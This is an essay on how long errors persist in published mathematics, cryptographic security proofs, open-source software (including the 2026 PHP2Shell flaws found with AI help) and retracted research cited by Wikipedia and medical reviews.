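Many mathematicians worry less about errors. Most of the editors Greiffenhagen interviewed accepted that some mistakes are unavoidable and trusted the community to find the ones in important papers eventually. Doron Zeilberger, in a remark John D. Cook quotes on his blog, calls most papers "leaves in the web of knowledge", which nobody reads or will use to prove anything else. An error in such a paper does no harm, and papers that others rely on get more scrutiny.

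Scrutiny does tend to come with use: Knuth was revising a textbook, Voevodsky was teaching, and Brent was trying to follow a preprint. But Roos's theorem was used a great deal, and that use may have hidden the flaw. The theorem is true for modules over a ring, its most familiar setting, so people who apply it only there will never see it fail, however many of them there are. A result that nothing else depends on can also be put to use later, as the 2016 prime formula was by Agélas. An author who builds on an obscure result may be its first careful reader, but may also not read it carefully.

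### Refuting a theorem without finding the mistake

In October 1998 Carlos Simpson posted a paper arguing that the main result of an earlier paper by Kapranov and Voevodsky could not be true. Kapranov and Voevodsky had claimed to prove that certain algebraic objects, called ∞-groupoids, capture the shape of a space up to continuous deformation. They had already considered a similar criticism and convinced each other that it did not apply. Voevodsky remained sure they were right until the autumn of 2013.

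Voevodsky gives two reasons for what he calls an "outrageous situation". First, Simpson had a counterexample but could not say where the proof went wrong, so the mistake might equally have been in the counterexample. Second, both Kapranov and Voevodsky had strong reputations by 1998. Other researchers stopped using the result, but none came forward to challenge the two men.

The mathematician Terence Tao distinguishes *local* from *global* errors. A local error is a step that does not follow from what came before. A global error shows up in the argument as a whole, for instance because the same reasoning would prove something known to be false. A reader can recognize a global error without knowing which step fails.

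Global errors are often easier to find. Simpson could study the claim and ignore the proof, and Brent's numerical test at s = 2 needs only the formula. By contrast, to find a faulty line, a reader must understand everything up to it, including whatever the author left out. Referees use global checks too. Greiffenhagen cites interviews with seven mathematicians in which referees described comparing a paper's results with what they already knew and checking in detail mainly what looked surprising. This works well against absurd claims but misses false theorems that sound plausible.

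A global check can also rule out an attempted repair. In 2018 Domínguez and Sienra, in *A complementary proof of Baker's theorem of completely invariant components*, offered a new proof to replace Baker's. Rempe-Gillen and Sixsmith replied that the new proof made no essential use of repeated application either. If it worked, it would also prove the broader claim, to which they had a counterexample, so they could reject the proof without identifying a wrong line.

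A flaw in a proof can also be found before a counterexample to the theorem. Duval spotted Baker's local error two years before anyone published a counterexample to the broader claim, and in the meantime the claim could still have been true. The counterexample is more useful to someone who wants to exploit a false theorem. Someone trying to repair the theorem usually needs the faulty line as well, because it indicates what extra condition would make the argument work.

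### How common errors are

Most figures for the error rate in mathematics are closer to folklore than to measurement. A former editor of *Mathematical Reviews*, which publishes reviews of papers that have already appeared, said "somewhat in jest" that half of all printed mathematics papers are flawed. Greiffenhagen repeats the remark and also mentions a 1935 book in which Lecat collected 500 published errors by 330 mathematicians. That count can't be turned into an error rate without the number of papers Lecat looked through.

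George Bergman, an algebraist at Berkeley, was an unusually careful reviewer for *Mathematical Reviews*. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport examined 51 of his reviews in *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers* (2022) and judged that 17 reported a serious error. Eight of those 17 papers contained an incorrect result, two of them because they relied on other papers that Bergman had found to be incorrect. Bergman wrote 84 reviews in all, of which 28 reported errors and 11 reported incorrect results.

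The 84 papers were not a random sample. All of them were in Bergman's specialty, ring theory, and Lamport says only that he knows of no reason why other fields should be much different. Even if the sample had been random, chance alone would leave the true share with errors anywhere between about 24 and 44 percent, and the share with incorrect results between about 7 and 22 percent. Lamport also had to judge whether each mistake was serious or a slip of the pen. He is reassured that he reached the same total of 17 twice, about 25 years apart, but the second time he counted one borderline review as error-free to match the first total, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Bergman may also have missed errors, which would make the true rate higher.

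Of the 28 papers with errors, 11 (39 percent) had an incorrect result, which does not fit especially well with Gwern's view that wrong proofs usually have right results. Some of those results may have needed only an extra condition, as Roos's did, and a paper can contain a false minor lemma alongside a true main theorem. In *More Wrong Things I Said in Papers*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says he had earlier admitted to four substantive errors in his published papers, none of which affected their main messages. Still, 39 percent is far too high to assume that a result holds when its proof is wrong.

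In several talks over about ten years, Lamport said that a third of published mathematics papers contain incorrect theorems. In *Errors in Proofs* (2019), he apologized and corrected the claim to say that a third contain incorrect proofs or theorems. By his counts, about 13 to 16 percent contain incorrect theorems.

Published corrections are a poor guide to the number of errors. Grcar studied how often journals print corrections and noted that few errors are reported this way. Fukui summarizes his finding as a very low rate of correction in mathematics, though the field is not notably freer of error than others. If close to a third of papers contain a serious error and corrections are rare, most of those errors have either gone unnoticed or are known only to a few specialists.

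Mathematicians still publish flawed proofs. Bernstein started his list partly because Wikipedia's list of flawed proofs concentrates on old examples and can leave the impression that mathematicians no longer make such mistakes. One of his entries points to Daniel Litt's January 2025 account of an attempted proof that repeatedly ran into recent papers that were wrong.

### Why observed lifetimes mislead

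The eleven errors in the first table lasted about 16 years on average, counting Kapranov and Voevodsky's only until 1998. This average is not a reliable estimate of how long errors in mathematics typically last, because the table includes only errors that somebody has found, and the longest-lasting errors are the least likely to have been found.

Suppose that every error has a 1 percent chance per year of discovery. The mean lifetime is then 100 years. Now look at the errors that appeared in print 40 years ago. With λ for the yearly rate and T for the time since publication, the share that people have found by now is

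1 − e^(−λT) = 1 − e^(−0.4) ≈ 33 percent,

and the average age at which they found them is

1/λ − T/(e^(λT) − 1) = 100 − 40/(e^0.4 − 1) ≈ 19 years.

Averaging the known cases gives 19 years, less than a fifth of the true figure, because it leaves out the two thirds of errors that are still in the literature.

Collecting more cases does not help much, because the observed average hardly depends on the true one once errors are hard to find:

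| Yearly chance of discovery | True mean lifetime | Share found after 40 years | Mean age of those found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years | 98% | 9 years |
| 5% | 20 years | 86% | 14 years |
| 1% | 100 years | 33% | 19 years |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 4% | 20 years |

Between the last two rows, the true lifetime grows tenfold, but the observed average rises by about one year. However well hidden the errors are, the average age of the known ones cannot rise above about 20 years, half the period since publication. The share of errors found is much more informative, but calculating it requires knowing how many errors there were originally.

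The same effect makes recent errors seem short-lived. By 2026, an error from 2016 can have an observed lifetime of at most about ten years, so the five-year lifetime of Vassilev-Missana's error is very weak evidence of how long errors of that kind last.

People who compile lists of errors prefer spectacular ones, so a flaw that lasted 46 years is more likely to be included than one that lasted two, which raises the average survival time. But the chance of discovery varies a great deal from paper to paper. Errors in widely read papers tend to be found early, so the ones that remain are increasingly in papers that few people read, and are less likely to be found than past discoveries suggest.

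A better estimate would require taking a batch of papers from one year, checking them all decades later, and comparing the errors found with those already on record. Bergman's reviews come closest to the checking step, but he read the papers when they were fairly new, and nobody has reported how many of the 28 faulty ones were ever corrected in print.

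## Old errors in security proofs and software that opened the way to attacks

A false theorem in cryptography is more dangerous than Baker's missing case, which nobody could have used to steal money. Companies build products that rely on cryptographic theorems, and thieves and intelligence agencies would want a counterexample to one.

### What a security proof promises

Cryptographers usually prove a scheme's security conditionally. They show that anyone who could break the scheme could use the same method to solve another problem that experts have long failed to solve, such as factoring very large numbers. They call this argument a *reduction*. It applies to a stated kind of attacker, with limits on what he can see, what he can get the system to do for him and how much computing power he has.

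Many encryption schemes use a block cipher, a component such as AES that scrambles data in blocks of 128 bits. A security theorem for such a scheme typically has the form

chance of breaking the scheme ≤ chance of breaking the cipher + c × q²/2¹²⁸,

where q is the number of blocks the attacker gets to see and c is a small constant. With c = 5 and a trillion blocks, the last term is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴. People who trust the cipher can then trust the scheme almost as much, and experts can concentrate their scrutiny on the cipher.

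A security proof's guarantee fails if the reduction contains a mistake, if real attackers can do something that the attacker in the theorem cannot, or if the underlying problem is easier to solve than people thought.

### OCB2: a case the proof overlooked

OCB2 encrypts a message and attaches a short tag that lets the recipient detect tampering. Rogaway built it from a component called XEX*, which makes the block cipher scramble each position in a message differently. XEX* has two modes: one takes less computation but is safe only if nobody can run it backwards, and the other is safe in both directions. The security theorem therefore requires that users never apply both modes to the same position label.

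OCB2 never uses both modes of XEX* under the same label when encrypting. But this can happen when a recipient decrypts a message that an attacker has made up, and the proof of OCB2 does not account for it. The theorem about XEX* does not cover that case, so the proof fails.

Inoue and Minematsu found their attack on OCB2 by accident. They were rereading its security proofs for educational purposes, and to see whether they could improve them, when they noticed what looked like a tiny gap. They firmly believed that OCB2 was secure, so they tried to repair the proof, and after several failed attempts they found a forgery attack.

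Inoue and Minematsu's first report showed that an attacker could produce a forgery after seeing the encryption of a single message whose content he mostly knew. With more encrypted messages, he could forge almost anything. The chance of forgery was close to certainty, although according to the theorem it should have been negligible. Inoue and Minematsu confirmed the forgeries on OCB2's reference code, but wrote that the attacks did not break OCB2's secrecy. Two weeks later Bertram Poettering announced that secrecy was broken as well, and three days after that Tetsu Iwata showed how to recover entire messages. Iwata named his conference talk on the case, *Attacks only get better* (2020), after a saying among cryptographers.

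The attacks on OCB2's secrecy require an attacker who can get altered messages decrypted, so they do not help someone who only records traffic. They also do not work against OCB1 or OCB3. Bernstein (2018) noted that Rogaway had been recommending OCB3 for years, but still called the OCB2 story "terrifying".

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27 issued a warning about OCB2 on 7 January 2019, about ten weeks after the first report of the flaw, and called the finding unexpected. By the time the next edition of the standard appeared without OCB2, four cryptographers, including the two who found the flaw, had published repaired versions with new proofs. Few products seem to have used OCB2 (the voice-chat program Mumble is the usual example), and no theft or eavesdropping using the flaw seems to have been reported.

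### XCB: the corrected proof was wrong too

XCB is a method for encrypting disks. A disk sector has a fixed size, which leaves no room for an authentication tag, so XCB is designed to make any change to the encrypted data scramble the whole sector when it is decrypted. David McGrew and Scott Fluhrer proposed it in 2004 without a security proof and published a revised version with one in 2007. The engineering body IEEE included the revised version in a storage standard in 2010.

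In 2013 Chakraborty and colleagues showed that the revised XCB was insecure for data that did not fill a whole number of blocks. They gave a new security proof for data that did, but that proof was also wrong. *Breaking the IEEE Encryption Standard XCB-AES in Two Queries* (Bhati and Andreeva, 2025) describes how an attacker can recover protected data after getting the system to perform one encryption and one decryption. XCB mixes data using a function whose output splits into separate contributions from different parts of the input, and the security proof did not properly account for this. Chakraborty and colleagues confirmed the attack in September 2024.

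XCB had a design weakness for 20 years, and other designers unknowingly copied it. Bhati and Andreeva broke two related schemes, HCI and MXCB, in the same way. Bernstein lists two groups that reported the error independently, four days apart, in autumn 2024. IEEE has since removed XCB from its standard.

The risk this poses to someone with an encrypted disk depends on what the attacker can reach. A thief with a switched-off drive cannot make it decrypt anything. A running storage system that processes data for outsiders is at greater risk, though the attacker must still be able to make it perform the right operations.

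In 2013, Chakraborty and colleagues examined XCB closely enough to break part of it, but they missed a worse problem in the part they thought was sound. Their correction probably made readers less wary, since experts had just examined the design and said which part was safe.

Four other entries in Bernstein's list concern published cryptographic proofs. Errors were reported about nine years after publication for the 1999 proof, thirteen years for the 2002 proof, two years for the 2003 proof and one year for the 2017 proof. Bernstein, who found the flaw in the 1999 proof, thinks its history shows how broken reviewing before publication is.

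### When the real attacker can do more

A correct security proof can fail to protect users if it describes the wrong attacker. Administrators use SSH to log in to remote computers over an encrypted connection. In 2002 Mihir Bellare, Tadayoshi Kohno and Chanathip Namprempre published security proofs for several variants of SSH's encryption. But in 2009 Martin Albrecht, Kenneth Paterson and Gaven Watson recovered small pieces of text from SSH connections and explained why the proofs did not cover their attack.

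The security proofs for SSH treated each encrypted message as a unit that arrives whole. Real software receives a message in fragments and starts acting on it before the rest has arrived, and an attacker can learn something about the message by watching how the software reacts. The practical gain was small, since an attack on the widely used OpenSSH software could recover 32 bits, or four characters, with a chance of about one in 260,000 per attempt. But rechecking the proofs line by line would not have revealed the problem, because they left out how software handles a partly received message.

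### A conjecture that many systems relied on

A security proof usually relies on a conjecture that some problem is hard, and that conjecture may be false. In autumn 2025, mathematicians disproved a conjecture that had helped set the security level of many blockchain systems.

These systems use SNARKs, short computer-generated certificates showing that a long calculation was done correctly. Checking the certificate takes far less time than repeating the calculation. Someone who could get a false certificate accepted might, for example, credit himself with money he does not have.

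Many SNARKs use a Reed–Solomon code to spread data out so that cheating shows up almost everywhere. The code treats k numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and writes down the polynomial's values at n points. The ratio ρ = k/n is its *rate*. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at fewer than k points, so a checker can detect large deviations from a correct encoding by sampling a few values. If a fraction δ of the values is wrong, the chance that t random samples all miss the problem is

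(1 − δ)ᵗ.

A larger δ lets the checker use fewer samples, which makes the certificate smaller. But designers can use a large δ only if the checking procedure reliably rejects everything that is at least that far from a correct encoding. Mathematicians had proved this for δ up to about 1 − √ρ. The *proximity gaps conjecture* was, roughly, that this holds nearly up to the theoretical limit of 1 − ρ.

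If ρ = 1/2 and the designers want a cheat to succeed with a probability of at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the checker needs 100 samples at the conjectured limit, where 1 − δ = 1/2, and 200 at the proven limit, where 1 − δ = √(1/2). The proven limit requires twice as many samples at every rate ρ, because (√ρ)²ᵗ = ρᵗ. Real systems have further sources of error, but this saving is the main reason the conjecture was attractive. According to *Proximity Gaps*, an explanation by zkSecurity, a firm that audits such systems, many projects assumed that the unproven values were safe.

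Then six papers on the subject appeared within a week. Veridise's *Proximity Gap and Correlated Agreement* links them to a prize that the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, had recently announced for settling the conjecture. Three of the papers disproved the conjecture in its strongest form. In one, *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures*, Crites and Stewart (2025) refuted several related conjectures that underpin modern proof systems. Another of the three came from Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues (2025), who include four of the five people who proposed the original conjecture. Soon afterwards, in *Small-field hash-based SNARGs are less sound than conjectured*, Fenzi and Sanso (2025) concluded that a class of systems already in use is less sound than had been conjectured.

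The disproofs had a modest practical effect, although some commentators called them a huge blow. They ruled out values close to the theoretical limit and left a large region undecided. zkSecurity estimates that moving to the nearest unrefuted values would increase certificate size and checking time by at most 2 to 3 percent. Retreating to proven values would roughly double both. In either case, producing a certificate would take about as long as before, because other work takes up most of that time.

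Moving only to the nearest values that have not been ruled out still relies on the conjecture, at slightly lower risk. In December 2025 the Ethereum Foundation asked the teams building proof systems for its blockchain to go further and reach 128 bits of *provable* security by the end of 2026, meaning a cheating chance of at most 2⁻¹²⁸ without assuming the conjecture.

The repair was easy partly because everyone knew they were relying on a conjecture, so designers could work out in advance what they would have to change if it failed. OCB2's users had no reason to make such a plan because they thought its security had been proved.

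### The dispute over provable security

Neal Koblitz, who co-invented elliptic-curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes have argued since 2004 that cryptographers trust security proofs too much. Bernstein says their 2019 survey collects many known flaws in such proofs, often outright errors. It also covers theorems that people overinterpret.

A well-known example is OAEP, a way of preparing messages for encryption with RSA. Bellare and Rogaway published it with a proof in 1994, and it went into widely used standards. In 2001 Victor Shoup showed that the proof did not establish the strong form of security people had assumed, and that no proof of the same general kind could. Other cryptographers soon found a proof that works specifically for RSA. The error had lasted seven years, but attackers could not use it against RSA with OAEP.

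Koblitz and Menezes also object to reductions that are valid but too weak to be useful. Suppose a theorem bounds the chance of breaking a scheme at 2⁶⁰ times the chance of solving the hard problem. If an attacker has a 2⁻⁸⁰ chance of solving the problem, the theorem does not rule out a 2⁻²⁰ chance, about one in a million, of breaking the scheme. An engineer who reads only that the scheme is "provably secure" will not know that the guarantee is this weak.

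Oded Goldreich, a leading theorist, replied in the essay *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006). He wrote that it felt "ridiculous" to answer such a claim, and accused Koblitz and Menezes of philosophical flaws and of misunderstanding theoretical research in cryptography. Ivan Damgård was more conciliatory in 2007. He thought that theorists and practitioners both tended to overlook what a security theorem means for a real application, and should think about it more consciously.

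OCB2 supports both sides of the argument over security proofs. Inoue and Minematsu found the attack by following a gap in its proof, so the proof did help expose the flaw, though only after fourteen years. The same style of proof then supported the repairs. XCB's original version had no proof for years, and this did not lead anyone to find its weakness sooner. But people had trusted OCB2 because of its proof, and a proof can persuade everyone except the few who check it that they need not look for flaws.

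It would help to know how often schemes with and without security proofs turn out to be broken. A fair comparison would be difficult because designers of serious schemes now nearly always supply a proof, and the few schemes without one are probably worse in other ways too.

### How long flaws survive in software

Researchers can measure the lifetimes of software flaws better than those of flawed proofs, because an open-source program's change history records when each line was written. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (2022), Nikolaos Alexopoulos and colleagues used such records to study several thousand vulnerabilities in large open-source projects. The vulnerabilities stayed in the code for an average of about four years before being fixed. The average was about two years for Chromium, the basis of Google's Chrome browser, and seven for the encryption library OpenSSL.

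The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, as they would if the detection rate were constant. With a mean of four years, e^(−20/4), or about 0.7 percent of vulnerabilities, would survive for twenty years. With OpenSSL's mean of seven years, nearly 6 percent would. We should therefore expect decades-old flaws in any large body of old code, even if the typical flaw is fixed quickly. The real share of old flaws is probably higher, because the measurements cover only flaws that somebody found. Observed lifetimes of mathematical errors are too short for the same reason. Alexopoulos and colleagues also found that the vulnerabilities fixed each year were getting older as the code aged.

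In 2026, AI models began to find many of these surviving errors. Anthropic announced in April that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an outsider crash a machine over the network. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many other programs use to process video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the flaw. A test can run a faulty line without exposing a fault that appears only under particular conditions, whereas the model could read the code and reason about what those conditions were.

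### PHP in October 2026

On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, the programming language behind about 70 percent of websites, released emergency fixes for two flaws nicknamed PHP2Shell. The flaws could let an outsider run their own programs on a web server without logging in. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, says they are more than a decade old.

People had known about one of the PHP flaws for two years, since an outside security audit found it in 2024, according to the PHP Foundation's account in Greig (2026), *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. The developers could not agree on a repair, because each option risked breaking existing programs or creating new problems. They also knew of no way to take over a server with the flaw, and the few people who understood that part of PHP were busy with other work. Work on the repair stalled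 and restarted for months.

The developers had noticed the defect but misjudged what an attacker could do with it. In 2024, nobody knew how to exploit it, but that reflected the skill of the searchers at the time, which later improved.

In August 2026 the security firm Calif found the first of the two flaws during an audit paid for by OpenAI, with help from OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. Google's security team Wiz independently found both flaws some weeks later. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Wiz also used GPT-5.6 Sol, along with a Google model and a tool of its own. Such overlap is to be expected when searchers share a tool, and an attacker with access to the same public models could have found the flaws too. OpenAI presented the discovery as evidence that AI can find such flaws before criminals do. Calif, which had used only generally available models, was more cautious and thought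 that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the choice of model.

The developers planned to give large web hosts the repair before announcing it. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026) blames leaked details and a broken embargo for the scramble that followed, in which organizations shut down websites before they had a repair to install. Whittaker thinks the embargo largely held. The two accounts may be closer than they sound, since enough leaked to frighten people but apparently not enough to let most attackers strike first. However, InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the repairs came out. The attacker may have stolen the details or found the flaws independently.

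Once the fixes were public, anyone could study what had changed. By 22 October, the network company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts to exploit PHP2Shell. But German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked, according to Constantin's *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (2026). Japanese banks had gone offline as a precaution.

Four days later the attacks were still increasing. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that decoy servers in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 requests from over 600 addresses. Another researcher, Adel Karimi, recorded 35 successful break-ins on decoys he had configured to be easy targets. The security firm Trail of Bits had meanwhile built, but not released, an attack that its chief executive said worked on ordinary servers under normal conditions. The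 flaws were therefore exploitable in practice, although most attackers had not yet managed to exploit them.

Reports of real victims are harder to assess. The security company Palo Alto Networks linked an attack on a European government agency to PHP2Shell, but withdrew the claim two days later because it could not confirm how the intruders had got in. As of 26 October, SC Media UK knew of no public report of a successful attack on a real organization. On 28 October, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls. The campaign was aimed at targets in four countries and reportedly reached a network linked to the US government. If that report is right, the flaws did real damage, but far less than the mass break-ins people had feared.

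Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the industry overreacted. The outcome alone cannot settle this, because the shutdowns and hurried repairs may be why so little happened. The attack was also difficult, which gave defenders more time, but nobody could have counted on that beforehand.

Constantin (2026), in *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix*, reports that the developers disclosed a third, related flaw in late October, after these repairs, but left it for a routine release because it needed what they called "a very unlikely combination" of settings. That may well be correct, but the same sort of judgment had failed for the flaw from 2024. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reports that PHP repaired seven more critical flaws on 19 November, one of which existed because an earlier PHP2Shell repair was incomplete.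 Whittaker notes that the PHP Foundation is receiving more and more bug reports, while the number of people available to deal with them has hardly changed.

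## How long withdrawn research stays in use

The developers of PHP could release a patch that removed the flaw from every server that installed it, but journal editors who learn of a serious error in a paper can only retract the paper and hope that people notice.

A flawed paper can mislead people before anyone doubts it, while the journal decides how to respond to the doubts, and after the retraction if people still rely on it. Most figures for the time to retraction combine the first two periods, because databases record publication and retraction dates but seldom when the doubts began.

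### From publication to retraction

*Slaying the Undead* (Joëts and Mignon, 2025) examines 25,480 research articles that journals had retracted by 2023, using dates from a database compiled by Retraction Watch, a news site that tracks retractions. The average time from publication to retraction was 1,045 days, or nearly three years. Journals retracted half of the papers within 640 days and a quarter within 285, but the slowest retraction came 81 years after publication.

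The mean is much larger than the median because a delay can't be shorter than zero but can be extremely long. If five papers take one, one, two, three and thirteen years to be retracted, the median is two years and the mean is four. The median describes a typical retraction, while the mean is more useful for estimating total exposure. A thousand papers with a mean delay of 1,045 days spend a total of about 2,900 years in the literature before retraction.

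The distribution of times to retraction suggests that some flawed papers are much easier to catch than others, as with software bugs. If every flawed paper had the same constant chance of retraction per day, the standard deviation would equal the mean and the median would be about 724 days. The actual standard deviation is higher than the mean, at 1,225 days, and the median is lower than 724.

Joëts and Mignon also estimated what speeds or slows a retraction when other factors are equal. Problems with data lengthen the delay by 51 percent, compared with papers withdrawn for no specified reason. A formal investigation by the journal lengthens it by 16 percent and plagiarism by 12.5 percent, while faulty referencing shortens it by 17 percent. So the papers most likely to contain false results tend to stay in the literature longest, probably because somebody has to obtain and check the raw data.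 Papers with more authors also take longer to retract. Predatory journals, which will publish almost anything for a fee, retract papers 24 percent faster than other journals, perhaps because the defects are obvious.

Their finding that subscription journals retract papers 29 percent faster than open-access ones is doubtful. They classify only 841 papers, about 3 percent, as coming from subscription journals, which is far too few, and the database field they used probably describes access to individual papers or notices. They also simulated several editorial policies and concluded that requiring authors to share data would help most. *The long persistence of retracted 'zombie' papers* (2026), a blog post about the study, cautions against reading much into this, since the results mostly follow from the simulation's assumptions about each policy.

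There is less evidence on how long journals take to act once somebody has raised a concern. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, cite a median of 22.1 months from the submission of concerns to a journal's first correction, for the publications of a single research group. That is slightly longer than the median of 640 days for the whole process among the papers Joëts and Mignon studied. One group's papers may be unusual, but journals' handling of complaints can evidently take up much of the total delay.

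Retraction can be slow even when authors cooperate. Retraction Watch's *Anatomy of a retraction* (2025) describes a case in which correcting the literature took six years, although the authors supported independent investigations and requested the retraction themselves. After the *Biochemical Journal* agreed to retract one paper, another seven months passed, a delay the publisher blamed on unforeseen staffing changes.

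A journal can warn readers in the meantime by publishing an *expression of concern*, a notice that it has doubts about a paper but has not reached a decision. Publishers vary widely in how often they do this. Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, found that such notices made up 27 percent of the database entries for SAGE, but only one of the more than 10,000 entries for IEEE.

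Oppenlaender's main comparison covers 46,087 retractions. The median delay ranges from about six weeks to more than four years:

| Publisher | Median delay in days | Retractions per 10,000 publications |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE | 41 | 17.7 |
| ACM | 189 | 5.7 |
| Hindawi | 480 | 320.0 |
| Elsevier | 558 | 4.0 |
| Springer Nature | 643 | 9.1 |
| IOS Press | 651 | 283.8 |
| Taylor & Francis | 758 | 6.5 |
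| SAGE | 818 | 5.5 |
| Wiley | 940 | 6.2 |
| PLoS | 1,568 | 26.8 |

A publisher can have a short delay without checking carefully. One that ignored every complaint about papers more than two years old would look very fast in this table. Nearly all of IEEE's retractions concern conference papers, and 94 percent of them are labeled as having a notice that gives little or no information. Conversely, PLoS may have a long median delay partly because it is willing to reopen old cases.

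### Why delays seem to be shrinking

The delay between publication and retraction appears to have fallen sharply. In *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries*, Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) examined 107 million papers published from 1992 to 2021, of which journals have retracted about 31,000. The median delay was about 21 years for retracted papers from 1992 and about two years for those from the last decade.

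Part of this fall is an illusion, for the same reason that observed lifetimes of mathematical errors mislead. Suppose that journals have always retracted flawed papers at the same constant rate, with a mean delay of ten years. In 2025, the median delay would be 6.6 years for retracted papers published in 1992 and 2.9 years for those published in 2018. Journals would seem to retract the recent papers more than twice as fast, only because half of the flawed papers from 2018 would not yet have been retracted.

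Venturini and colleagues left out papers published after 2021 to limit this bias, but that doesn't remove it. The same bias affects Joëts and Mignon's finding that the delay shrinks by 7 percent with each later year of publication, because their data end in 2023.

But the bias can't explain the whole fall. If the rate of retraction were constant, the median delay for papers from 1992 could be at most about 16 years, half the time since publication. It is actually 21 years, so at least half of these retractions came in about 2013 or later. Journals and their critics must have become more active, and they went back to old papers as well as new ones. It's reasonable to believe that retraction has become faster, but two years probably underestimates how long flawed papers from the past decade will typically stand.

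### After the retraction: Wikipedia

Scientists may keep citing a paper after it is retracted. The Scientist's *Integrity Concerns Fail to Slow Citation of Problematic Papers* describes an analysis of 172 clinical trial papers by the same author, which found that retractions and expressions of concern had little effect on how often others cited them. Citation is only a rough measure of reliance, though, because people also cite retracted papers to criticize them.

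Wikipedia keeps every past version of every page, so researchers can check when a citation was added. In *When Collaborative Maintenance Falls Short*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025) found 1,181 citations of retracted papers in the English edition. Editors had added 608 of them before the retraction, and 237 afterwards without mentioning the retraction in the text. Shi and colleagues call these 845 citations, 71.6 percent of the total, problematic.

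The label "problematic" is harsh on the editors. An editor who cites a paper five years before its retraction has done nothing wrong, but the citation counts as problematic even if another editor removes it the day after the retraction. By October 2024, editors had removed 464 of the 845 problematic citations and added a warning in the text to another 103. That left 278 uncorrected, or 24 percent of all the citations in the study.

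The median time to correction was 1,344 days, or 3.68 years, counting from when the paper was both retracted and cited on the page. Shi and colleagues used a method that accounts for citations still awaiting correction, so this figure doesn't have the bias that affects the retraction delays. But two of their choices make Wikipedia look slower. They left out 81 citations that editors had dealt with before the journal retracted the paper. They also counted a citation as uncorrected if the only warning was in the reference list, where a program called RetractionBot automatically adds one, because they reasoned that many readers never look at the references. That is probably true.

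Citations of highly cited papers took longer to correct. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of a paper's citation count was associated with a 35 percent longer delay. Shi and colleagues suggest that editors hesitate to remove a paper whose claims are widely accepted. The authority that comes with heavy use seems to have outweighed any benefit from extra readers here, whereas in mathematics heavy use tends to bring scrutiny. Corrections came sooner on pages with more editors, and for papers that were free to read or had attracted attention on Twitter.

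The subject mattered even more. According to Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds*, the median time to correction was 228 days in the physical sciences, 1,846 in the health sciences and 2,720 in the life sciences. The delay in the health sciences is worrying because readers are most likely to act on what they read about health.

Laura Kurek, who studies Wikipedia at the University of Michigan, told Retraction Watch that "Wikipedia eventually gets it right" and noted that retracted papers make up less than 0.1 percent of the scientific papers it cites. Shi replied that this mainly reflects how rare retractions are. His data support him, at least for health: Wikipedia cites 2.2 percent of retracted health science papers, but only 0.64 percent of those that haven't been retracted. This is probably because striking results attract both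 Wikipedia editors and critics.

### Retracted trials in medical reviews

Doctors usually rely on *systematic reviews*, which gather all the clinical trials on a question, and *meta-analyses*, which combine the trials' results into one estimate. Committees then write treatment guidelines based on the reviews. A retracted trial can therefore influence treatment through documents whose readers have never heard of it.

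Xu and colleagues traced this route for 1,330 retracted trials in a project called VITALITY. Of these, 312 had gone into meta-analyses in 847 systematic reviews. The team reproduced 3,902 of these meta-analyses exactly, then recalculated each one without the retracted trials. In 8.4 percent, the estimated effect changed direction, for example from favouring a treatment to favouring the alternative. In 16 percent, the result gained or lost statistical significance, the conventional test of whether chance could easily explain it. About a fifth of the analyses changed in at least one of these ways.

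A 2006 review combined eight trials to test whether droperidol, a drug against nausea after surgery, causes dizziness. Journals have since retracted all eight, so the review no longer contains any evidence on the question. A 2014 guideline that drew on this review described the safety of anti-nausea drugs as "well established considering the huge amount of clinical data available". That may still be true of the drugs as a group, but the review can no longer support it for droperidol and dizziness.

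The recalculations don't show that the retracted trials were wrong. Xu and colleagues compared trials retracted for data problems with trials retracted for other reasons. Removing the trials with data problems changed the direction of the effect in 8.5 percent of analyses, and removing the others changed it in 8.0 percent. If false data were the main cause of these changes, the difference would probably be larger. Many meta-analyses include only a handful of trials, so removing any one of them can change the result. The changes may reflect how fragile these analyses are as much as how badly false results have distorted them.

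Xu and colleagues also identified 157 guidelines and similar documents that used evidence from 68 of the most seriously affected reviews. These documents may be wrong, but they aren't necessarily. In another of the study's examples, the guideline cites the review but doesn't use the result that changed.

Of the 847 reviews, 324 (38 percent) appeared after a journal had retracted at least one of the trials in them. These are harder to excuse, because the reviewers could have found the retraction by searching a public database. Reviews in leading journals may do somewhat better. The French research centre CRESS describes a 2025 study of 50 affected reviews from the 25 leading general medical journals. Of those reviews, 74 percent had appeared before the retractions.

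Checks made before a systematic review is published cannot catch a trial that a journal retracts later, so someone has to go back and correct the review. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* cites a finding that only 5 percent of systematic reviews were corrected after a retraction.

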